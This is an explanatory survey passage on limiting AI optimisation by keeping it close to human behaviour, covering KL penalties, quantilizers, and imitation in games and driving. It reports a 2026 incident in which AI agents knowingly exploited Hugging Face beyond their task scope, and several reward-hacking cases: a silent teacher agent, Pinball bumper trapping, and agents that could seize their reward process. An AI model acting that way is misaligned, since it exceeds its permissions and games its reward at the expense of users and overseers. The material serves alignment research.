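Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's argument along with five others. One of the five is that, because good prediction requires deciding what to think about, the part of the system that makes these decisions might seek control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest model of their consequences covers only that calculation. A part with such a model would have no reason to interfere with anything outside. This seems plausible, but it depends on which model a system would learn, and nobody has tested it on the kind of system they have in mind.

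Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He grants that alien motivations are a real problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. But even small flaws in human-like motivations could be dangerous in such a system, and he thinks we don't need to build one.

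### What the AI was supposed to do

Many researchers define alignment by what someone wants or intends. Human behaviour is then only evidence about that target, and Großmann stresses that this evidence is incomplete. He adds that harm doesn't prove misalignment either, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and that a misaligned system may happen to cause none. Because nobody can observe an intention directly, people can also easily reconstruct one afterwards and call almost any bad result unintended. Großmann therefore wants the target to be set before the system acts.

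A human policy meets this standard well, because researchers can record it in advance and nobody can rewrite it after something goes wrong. But it leaves out the person's reasons. Großmann cites a proposal for "cognitive alignment", under which an AI should weigh the considerations in a decision as the person does, not merely pick the same option.

Sometimes it is clear enough what an AI was meant to do that we can call its behaviour misaligned without knowing how often a human would have done the same. Großmann recalls the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

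When the target isn't clear, it can help to find the cause of a difference. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes varying an agent's prompts, role, objectives and constraints and checking whether the gap between it and people changes. A gap that persists suggests a cause in the model itself, such as its memory or the way it represents the world, while one that changes suggests a cause in how people have deployed it. If the disk assistant stopped deleting files once its developer no longer rewarded it for gigabytes freed, the reward would be the likely cause.

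They would close some gaps between human and AI behaviour and keep others. A clinical assistant should follow the same evidence and standards as doctors, so a gap there is usually a fault. Psychologists, however, can use an agent's lack of fatigue and emotion to see which patterns of human reasoning appear without them. Other gaps, such as a poor grasp of cause and effect, are reasons not to use the agent as a stand-in for people on certain questions. The framework comes with no experiments, and finding the cause of a gap doesn't show whether the gap is bad. But its method of varying the conditions would expose the agent in the lava simulation if somebody thought to remove the guardrails.

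### Another meaning of misalignment

Cognitive scientists sometimes use "divergence" and "misalignment" differently. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a draft that had not been peer reviewed, uses "divergence" for a difference in judgements and "misalignment" for a difference in the internal representations behind them. For a single claim, divergence is the difference between the probabilities two people give it. To measure misalignment, researchers can ask each person how similar various items are and compare the answers. If the colour I see as red looks green to you, our representations are still aligned as long as we both find red closer to purple than to green.

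Oktar and colleagues' main example is the dispute over whether the sun or the earth is at the centre of the universe. Early versions of the two theories gave nearly the same positions for the planets, so two astronomers could predict tonight's sky with almost no divergence while picturing the universe in very different ways. Oktar and colleagues conclude that either kind of difference can occur without the other.

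A difference in representation doesn't always lead to misalignment in the sense used in AI safety. An assistant might represent files only by size and date, while the user thinks about the people and events in them. As long as the assistant asks before deleting anything, the user loses nothing. But the difference does suggest where trouble could start. For example, an assistant that didn't ask might delete a large, old folder of wedding photographs.

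Oktar and colleagues also warn against training that only reduces divergence. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they favour answers the raters agree with. The model may then lose the ability to express disagreements that would have revealed how differently it and the raters represent the matter.

### How strong the evidence is

Divergence is evidence of misalignment to the extent that a misaligned AI would be more likely than an aligned one to produce it. KL instead compares the AI with humans. In the full-disk example, a deletion makes the odds that the AI handled the request, rather than a human colleague, 10 times higher. To judge whether the AI is misaligned, we need to know how often an *aligned* assistant would delete files without asking.

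Suppose a misaligned assistant does so in 10% of requests, and we start with odds of 1 to 20 that ours is misaligned.

| What an aligned assistant would do | Its chance of deleting unasked | One deletion multiplies the odds by | New probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as people do | 1% | 10 | 33% |
| Also delete files that it knows to be duplicates | 8% | 1.25 | 6% |
| Never delete without permission | 0 | no limit | 100% |

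The human column can stand in for an aligned assistant only if the people in it decide well and have the same relevant information and abilities as the AI, and if the listed actions differ in ways the user cares about. Under these conditions, an AI taking an action that people almost never take is strong evidence of misalignment. If the AI can see things that the people couldn't, the same action may be almost no evidence. When a rule is fixed in advance, as in the last row, a single violation is decisive, and we don't need to estimate human behaviour.

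A low divergence is reassuring only about situations like those observed. In the lava simulation, the careful agent and the one that took the shortcut failed equally rarely in tests, so even 100,000 test runs would barely change the odds that the agent being tested is the careful one.

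## Optimising for reward while staying close to human behaviour

A developer can measure an assistant's divergence from human behaviour during training, and subtract it from the reward as a penalty, instead of only measuring it afterwards. Explicable Policy Search penalises divergence from the policy an observer expects. The methods below penalise divergence from what people actually do, or from a model trained on it.

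### The penalised objective

The assistant looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(AI || human)

where β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. (This β works the opposite way from the one in noisy rationality. There a large β meant sharper choices, and here it keeps the AI close to people.)

To find the best policy in a single state, write r(a) for the reward of action a. Since r(a) equals β × ln exp(r(a)/β), both parts of the objective fit into one sum:

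−β × Σ AI(a) × ln( AI(a) / (human(a) × exp(r(a)/β)) )

The products human(a) × exp(r(a)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a policy. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives one:

best(a) = human(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

With this policy in the sum, the objective becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(AI || best)

The first term does not depend on the AI's policy. The second is a KL divergence with a minus sign in front, so it is zero if the AI follows the policy called "best" and negative otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore "best", in which the probability of each action is its human probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalised.

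Suppose the developer of the disk assistant rewards freed space, with 0 for asking, 1 for archiving and 3 for deleting. At a β of 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the human probabilities (0.70, 0.29 and 0.01) by these gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.689, gives new probabilities of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

| β | Ask | Archive | Delete | Expected reward | KL from the human policy |
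|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

As β grows, the assistant comes closer to imitating people, and as it shrinks, to maximising the proxy. Even with a small β, the assistant can only choose actions that people sometimes take. If the human column came from the careful administrator who never deletes unasked, the assistant would never delete unasked at any β, because the multiplier would apply to a probability of zero.

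The formula assumes the reward is correct, so only the rarity of deletion restrains the assistant, and the strength of that restraint depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who counted half-gigabytes instead of gigabytes would unintentionally raise the rate of deletion from 12% to 59%.

### Rewards that come later

An assistant gets no immediate reward for asking a question, but the answer may give it permission to delete files. To account for this, we replace the immediate reward in the formula with that reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. The value of a state is β × ln Z, with Z calculated for that state, and it equals the best score the assistant can get from that point on. We can calculate these values by starting from the last decision and working backwards.

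Suppose the user always replies by naming files that can be deleted, and that people who have her permission delete those files 90% of the time and archive them 10% of the time. With the same rewards and a β of 1, having the answer is worth ln(0.9 × e³ + 0.1 × e), or 2.91. Asking is now worth almost as much as deleting, and people ask far more often than they delete without asking. The best policy therefore asks in 93% of cases and deletes without asking in 1.5%, down from 12% when the assistant looked only one step ahead.

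Looking ahead won't always help. If the user were slow to answer and the assistant discounted later rewards heavily, the advantage of asking would disappear again.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

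We can make this literal by subtracting 3 from every reward, which changes Z but not the policy. At a β of 1, the multipliers become 0.05 for asking, 0.14 for archiving and 1 for deleting. We can then treat each multiplier as the probability that the action is right. Someone who starts with the probabilities in the human column and learns that the action taken was right would update them to 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. By rewarding free space, the developer has in effect claimed that deleting is twenty times as likely to be right as asking, which she probably would not have said if asked.

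Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why language models need the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and a model that can write only one thing is undesirable even if the reward is perfect. They cite work on translation, summarising, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or more repetitive. They also note that some methods get comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning. They attribute the success of penalised reinforcement learning to the divergence.

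A developer can also use the Bayesian form to impose a strict rule, by multiplying the probabilities of forbidden responses by 0 and those of all others by 1. Forbidding unasked deletion would change the human column to 0.707, 0.293 and 0, which diverges from the original by only 0.01 nats.

The Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues admit. They also note that it has yet to explain why reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula produces exactly this relationship in at least one case. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimum gains σ × √(2 × KL) over the reference, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

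### A penalty or a budget

Instead of penalising divergence, a developer can set a limit on it. The best policy has the same form, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. Our example AI has a divergence of 0.191 nats, and a limit of that size corresponds to a β of about 1.17. The resulting assistant asks 46% of the time, archives 45% and deletes 9%. The example AI asks 50% of the time, archives 40% and deletes 10%, and it gets 99% as much reward, so it could easily be the product of such training.

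The penalty and the budget behave differently when the reward is badly wrong. A large enough reward for deletion outweighs any fixed β, but under a budget of 0.191 nats, the assistant can't delete in more than about 12% of cases, however large the reward. However, an assistant with a budget would use all of it even when the rewards barely differ. If the rewards were 0, 0.001 and 0.003, it would still delete in 9% of cases, while a penalised assistant with a β of 1 would hardly move from the human policy.

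Developers can approximate a fixed limit on divergence by stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares this early stopping with an explicit penalty on divergence, drawing on experiments by Gao and colleagues. For the same divergence, training with the penalty produced more proxy reward but no more true reward.

### Imitation and the other direction of KL

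Behavioural cloning uses no reward and minimises KL(human || AI). Training can't change the entropy of human behaviour, so this means maximising the average log probability that the AI gives to human actions. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (Osa and Ota, 2026) gives this formulation for robots, averaging over the states in the demonstrations. A perfect learner with unlimited data from our example would reproduce the human column. The cloned policy often serves as the reference policy for later training on a reward.

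Some researchers also use KL(human || AI) as the penalty during that later training, which greatly changes the optimum. The optimal probability of an action a is then β × human(a) / (c − r(a)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the full-disk example with β = 1, the assistant deletes 62% of the time, compared with 12% under the usual penalty.

The assistant would do the same if the human column came from the administrator who never deletes. This direction of KL penalises the assistant for neglecting actions that people take, but an action that people never take adds no penalty of its own. A developer who chooses this direction therefore has to penalise dangerous actions in the reward.

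### Quantilizers

Unlike a penalty, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how many times more often the AI may take a particular action than people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes it in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of human behaviour. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to how often people take it.

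In the full-disk example with q = 0.1, the best tenth of human behaviour consists of all the deletions (0.01) and part of the archiving (0.09), so the assistant deletes in 10% of cases and archives in the rest. With q = 0.5, it deletes in 2% of cases, archives in 58% and asks in 40%.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves the property behind the method's guarantee. Actions below the cut-off have probability zero, and those above it have the human probability divided by q. An action at the cut-off gets something in between. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the human policy. Now let cost(a) be any harm the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

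Σ quantilizer(a) × cost(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ human(a) × cost(a)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if a human acted. If an unasked deletion costs the user £100 and nothing else costs her anything, people cost her £1 per request on average, and the 0.1-quantilizer costs her £10, exactly the limit.

The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if we can't tell which apple is rotten. No other policy with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward. A policy that gave any action more than 1/q times its human probability would break the guarantee if that action carried all the cost. Among policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer puts as much probability as possible on the actions with the highest proxy reward.

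A KL budget protects against rare disasters much less well than a quantilizer does. If people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, an AI with a KL budget of 0.191 nats could take it about 2% of the time, or 21,000 times as often. A 0.1-quantilizer could take it at most ten times as often as people do.

A quantilizer can be only so much better than the people it draws on, and the cap has to hold for everything it does. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps on separate decisions multiply. If an assistant quantilizes ten decisions separately with q at 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was for people, so the cap no longer offers any protection. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then someone has to estimate how likely people are to carry out each plan.

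The guarantee also covers only harms that the proxy leaves out, not benefits. Carey shows that when the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good but not arbitrarily bad, either imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing, and that when it has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three games with flawed rewards, using human play as the base. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line but earns its reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward but earns its reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited the flaw every time, and quantilizers did better than these agents. Compared with simple imitation,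 a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

Of the three games, the guarantee applied only to Pinball. The quantilizers for Pinball were networks that imitated the best of 380 recorded human games. The best 1% is about four games, so a lack of data may be to blame.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses scepticism about this whole approach. It argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part, and would probably reduce performance too much to justify the added safety.

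### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

In some games, an AI can stay close to human play without playing any worse. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from networks that imitate human players of chess and Go. These networks choose a move without looking ahead, and they play worse than the strong players they imitate. The paper adds a search that explores possible continuations and weighs how good each move looks against how likely a human would be to play it. Earlier work had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises reward with a KL(human || AI) penalty.

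The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program predicted correctly. The last column uses the weakest pull towards human play tested.

| Players | Imitation network alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
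| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains are small but well outside the margin of error of about 0.1. In chess they grow with the players' skill, which makes sense if stronger players plan further ahead, since a program that searches a little would then model them better than one that doesn't search. The search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings they won over 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better than it did. The programs didn't play against people.

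Diplomacy is a harder case because seven players move at the same time, each needs the others' cooperation, and an agent that does well against copies of itself may fail with human partners. Jacob and colleagues used a version without messages between players. Their agent maximised its expected score minus λ times KL(AI || human).

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. Two agents from earlier work, trained by reinforcement learning alone, predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders. In games among eight different agents, the agent with the small penalty took 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for the best agent that searched without a penalty and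 7.9% for imitation.

These results date from 2021. Hu and colleagues (2022), working on the cooperative card game Hanabi, and Bakhtin and colleagues (2023), working on Diplomacy, later applied the penalty during learning as well as search. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting agents coordinated better with human partners.

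### Driving among people

Conventions matter even more in traffic. Cars that learn by driving among copies of themselves may all learn to drive on the opposite side of the road from human drivers.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent this with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They cloned a reference policy from the recordings, then trained simulated cars together in 200 traffic scenes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and a penalty on KL(human || AI). They tested the cars one at a time in 10,000 new scenes where every other vehicle followed its recorded human path.

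| Agent | Reached its destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Reward and penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

When driving among copies of themselves, agents trained with the penalty reached their destinations 86.7% of the time, and those trained without it 85.7%. The 93% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the training scenes. The penalty made the largest difference when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. A collision rate of one in seven is still very high, although some collisions were unavoidable because the recorded cars couldn't brake.

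Later work has improved on these figures considerably. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained agents for 20 billion steps, compared with 140 million for the 2024 agents, and also deducted a point for a collision or for leaving the road. They varied the amount of human data used for the reference policy. Without any, the agent caused a collision in 2.1% of 10,000 new scenes. The rate fell to 1.4% with 10 minutes of human driving and 0.7% with 30 minutes, but more data made little difference (0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with 30 hours). The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, with 30 minutes of data, the agents left the road slightly more often with the penalty than without it (1.4% against 0.6%).

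An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher on a standard test of realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, so the agent that most resembled human drivers was not the safest. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the penalised agents caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues tested all the agents against recordings and simple simulated drivers, and leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

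Papers still differ in the direction of the penalty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also uses KL(human || AI), so that agents keep the habits that are likely under the reference policy but can adapt to local traffic. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses KL(AI || human), with a reference model that receives information about the whole scene, while the agents receive only information about what is near them.

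Chang and colleagues also tested whether a simpler reward could replace the KL penalty: the log probability that the reference model gives to each action. Agents trained with this reward scored 0.69 on realism, no better than the 0.70 of agents trained on the task alone, while agents trained with the KL penalty scored 0.73. The simpler reward lacks the penalty's entropy term, so it made the agents' behaviour less varied.

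Chang and colleagues found that the reference model doesn't need to be very good. Agents trained with a reference model that scored only 0.64 for realism still scored 0.73 themselves. In driving, the task reward can correct many of the reference model's faults, since a car loses points for leaving the road even if the reference model would have left it too.

### What language models stay close to

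In language-model training, the reference policy is usually an earlier version of the same model. If that version has only learned to predict text, it is a fairly direct model of human writing. But developers have often trained it to follow instructions before they optimise for reward, and Binz and colleagues found that such training makes models slightly worse at predicting people. The penalty then keeps the new model close to an existing assistant, and the measured divergence does not include how far that assistant had already moved from human behaviour.

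Replacing the reference after each round of training lets the model move further from the original reference, even if β stays the same. Suppose a developer trains the disk assistant with a β of 2, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/2) again, so two rounds are equivalent to one round with a β of 1, and four rounds to one with a β of 0.5. Deletions rise from 1% to 59%.

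Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017, limits how much each update can change the probabilities of actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as an implicit form of KL regularisation. The limit keeps training stable, but many small updates can still move the model far from human behaviour.

Some current training methods include a KL penalty and others don't. Group relative policy optimisation, a 2024 method that developers have used to train reasoning models, includes both a KL penalty towards a reference model and PPO's limit on each step. In *DAPO*, a published recipe for training such models, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept a limit on each step but left out the penalty. They argued that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

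The task probably explains much of the difference. A driving agent has to fit in with people, so human-likeness is one of its developers' goals. A model that solves mathematical problems earns its reward from a program that checks the answer, and its developers may see no need for its reasoning to resemble human writing. The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their full training objectives, so outsiders can't tell how much weight, if any, the penalty now has in training these models.

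## How a strong optimiser gets round a divergence limit

Developers limit KL divergence to keep an agent close to its reference policy. But the limit applies to an average log ratio, and an agent that is good at raising its reward can find behaviour that is very unlike a human's and adds little to this average.

### What a budget buys

Suppose the reference policy does something with probability q. An agent can do it every time for ln(1/q) nats, by always acting as the reference policy does on the occasions when it does that thing. A budget of 10 nats is therefore enough to turn a 1-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Raising the probability from q to some p below 1 costs less:

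p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Probability under the reference policy | Nats to make it as likely as not | Nats to make it certain | Probability after spending half a nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 49.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 6.91 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 13.82 | 5% |

The divergence needed to make an event certain grows slowly as the event gets rarer: an event a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9 nats more. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the same arithmetic to ask how far a company can push a vendor's model away from its default recommendation. Overturning a default that the model gives 90% of the time takes at least 0.51 nats, and overturning a 99.9% default takes at least 2.76.

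A small limit per token can allow a large total divergence, since 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response. The agent can also divide this total unevenly between tokens. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so after three rhyming answers it predicts a fourth. An agent that rhymes therefore diverges from the model's predictions mostly in the first few rhymes, and later rhymes add little.

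### The rise and fall of the true reward

The best-known measurements of what happens as an agent spends more come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward suggested that all was well. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

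gain in true reward = d × (α − β × ln d), where d = √KL

and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve returns to zero at e² times the divergence at which it peaks, so an agent that spends about 7.4 times the best budget ends up no better than the model it started from.

Gao and colleagues also tried *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As divergence increased, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both to improve the true reward and to damage it. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large for another.

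The same curve fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to human-written ones. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

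In theory, too, moderate optimisation can be better than strong optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

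The right amount depends on how much the developer knows about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain when true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of pairs of responses that people have compared, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is only about σ × √(2 × ln N) above the average. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons are enough to use a budget of about ln 600, or 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons raise this to only 8.7 nats.

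To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the data support very slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a model had already written and didn't train a new policy. Their theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why the true reward fell when Gao and colleagues optimised harder. In the theory's main construction, the proxy is the best estimate that the data allow, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected true reward.

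### Close to the model, far from the person

One explanation for the fall, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the reference policy is only a model of the people it imitates, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to them.

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the *triangle inequality*, by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other. Suppose a model of the careful administrator, who never deletes files unasked, gives deletion a probability of 0.005. Then KL(administrator || model) is 0.005 nats, an excellent fit. An AI that copies the model exactly has a KL(AI || model) of zero, but its KL(AI || administrator) is infinite, because it sometimes deletes files unasked and she never does.

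Cohen and colleagues' counterexample, here with our own numbers, doesn't require infinite divergences. If people delete once in a million requests and the model predicts once in a thousand, KL(human || model) is only about 0.001 nats. An AI that always deletes has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model and 13.8 from people. Training on human data can make KL(human || model) small, but we can infer little from that about how far an agent within its divergence budget can be from people.

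### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that such mistakes in the model persist even in an ideal imitator with a great deal of data.

This imitator considers every computer program that might predict the human's actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then adjusts the weights based on how well each program predicts the human's behaviour. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be run in practice, but it is a standard mathematical model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

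Some events have never happened before but are easy to describe, such as the first request of the year 2030. For every program that predicts the human well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until that request and then predicts that she will maximise the AI's reward. Both programs fit every record from before 2030 equally well. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, these longer programs together hold at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total weight, about one part in a billion. The imitator must therefore give at least that probability to reward-maximising behaviour when the request arrives.

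An agent can copy the imitator until 2030, with zero divergence from it, and then switch to different behaviour. The switch adds at most 30 bits (20.8 nats) of divergence over the rest of the agent's life. This bound holds even if the human would never behave as the agent does after the switch.

The theorem applies to any imperfect reward and any level of reward below the maximum. The extra instructions consist of a description of the event and the reward, a fixed amount of code for finding a good policy, and a number that combines the target level of reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that the length of this last part is harder to interpret, although any simple pattern in how well the imitator predicts would shorten it. To conclude that the policy is dangerous, they must also assume that a near-maximal reward is itself a bad sign.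 They have in mind an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that determines it.

More data helps, but extremely slowly. As the record gets longer, simple events stop being new, and the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. This is because some huge round number of steps always lies ahead, and round numbers have short descriptions.

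That proof covers events at any time in the future, so it doesn't show that an agent will meet a simple new event within its working life. As practical evidence, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous data sets.

A limit on total variation would be worse, because the agent would raise the probability of only the actions that maximise its reward, even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of the human. If our administrator asks with probability 0.70 and archives with probability 0.30, an agent rewarded for free space and allowed a total variation of 0.1 from her policy would delete in 10% of cases. Any finite limit on KL divergence from her policy would rule out deletion, because she never deletes.

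### A teacher who says nothing

No one can train an agent against the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a real language model has the same weakness. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote a student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward.

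Mixtral was also the teacher's reference policy. Earlier attempts with a constant penalty per token had failed. The penalty was too small to matter when the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to stop the strategy kept the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore set a firm limit of 10 or 20 nats on the teacher's total divergence over a 256-token conversation.

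The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so many more of them fit in a conversation. The teacher used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral gave further silences a higher probability. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't keep the whole conversation silent.

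Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with more optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 20 nats against Mixtral itself | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget of 10 nats against Mixtral itself | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget of 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

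The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the direction is clear in every row. Doubling conversation length without changing the total budget halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

Making a 1-in-22,000 event certain takes ten nats of divergence. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverges more from the people who wrote the training text than from the model of them. But they are guessing about the data rather than measuring it. Some web pages contain scripts or worksheets with blank lines, and Mixtral might have learned the pattern from those.

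The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering a predictive model into simple behaviour, in this case silence, which the model then continues. Silence is simple in itself, but the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because a short program can describe it as "whatever maximises the reward". Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to test that case. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

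### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, introduced in an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of still-plausible models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

Suppose two models of how a colleague would handle a full disk remain plausible. The first gives a probability of 0.70 to asking, 0.29 to archiving and 0.01 to deleting. The second gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it asks with probability 0.60, archives with probability 0.29 and never deletes. These probabilities add up to 0.89, and with the remaining probability of 0.11 the imitator asks a human what to do.

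If the true human policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the human would never take, so an agent with any chance of taking such an action would exceed every finite limit. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

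The guarantee doesn't make a large budget safe. With 10 nats, the agent can always take an action that the human takes only once in 22,000 occasions, whereas a quantilizer would cap how much more often than the human it could take that action.

Keeping the true policy in the set is also difficult. To be 99% sure of never dropping it, the imitator must set its plausibility threshold below 1% of the weight it gave the true policy at the start, and nobody knows that weight. A lower threshold keeps more models in the set, so their predictions differ more often and the imitator requests help more often.

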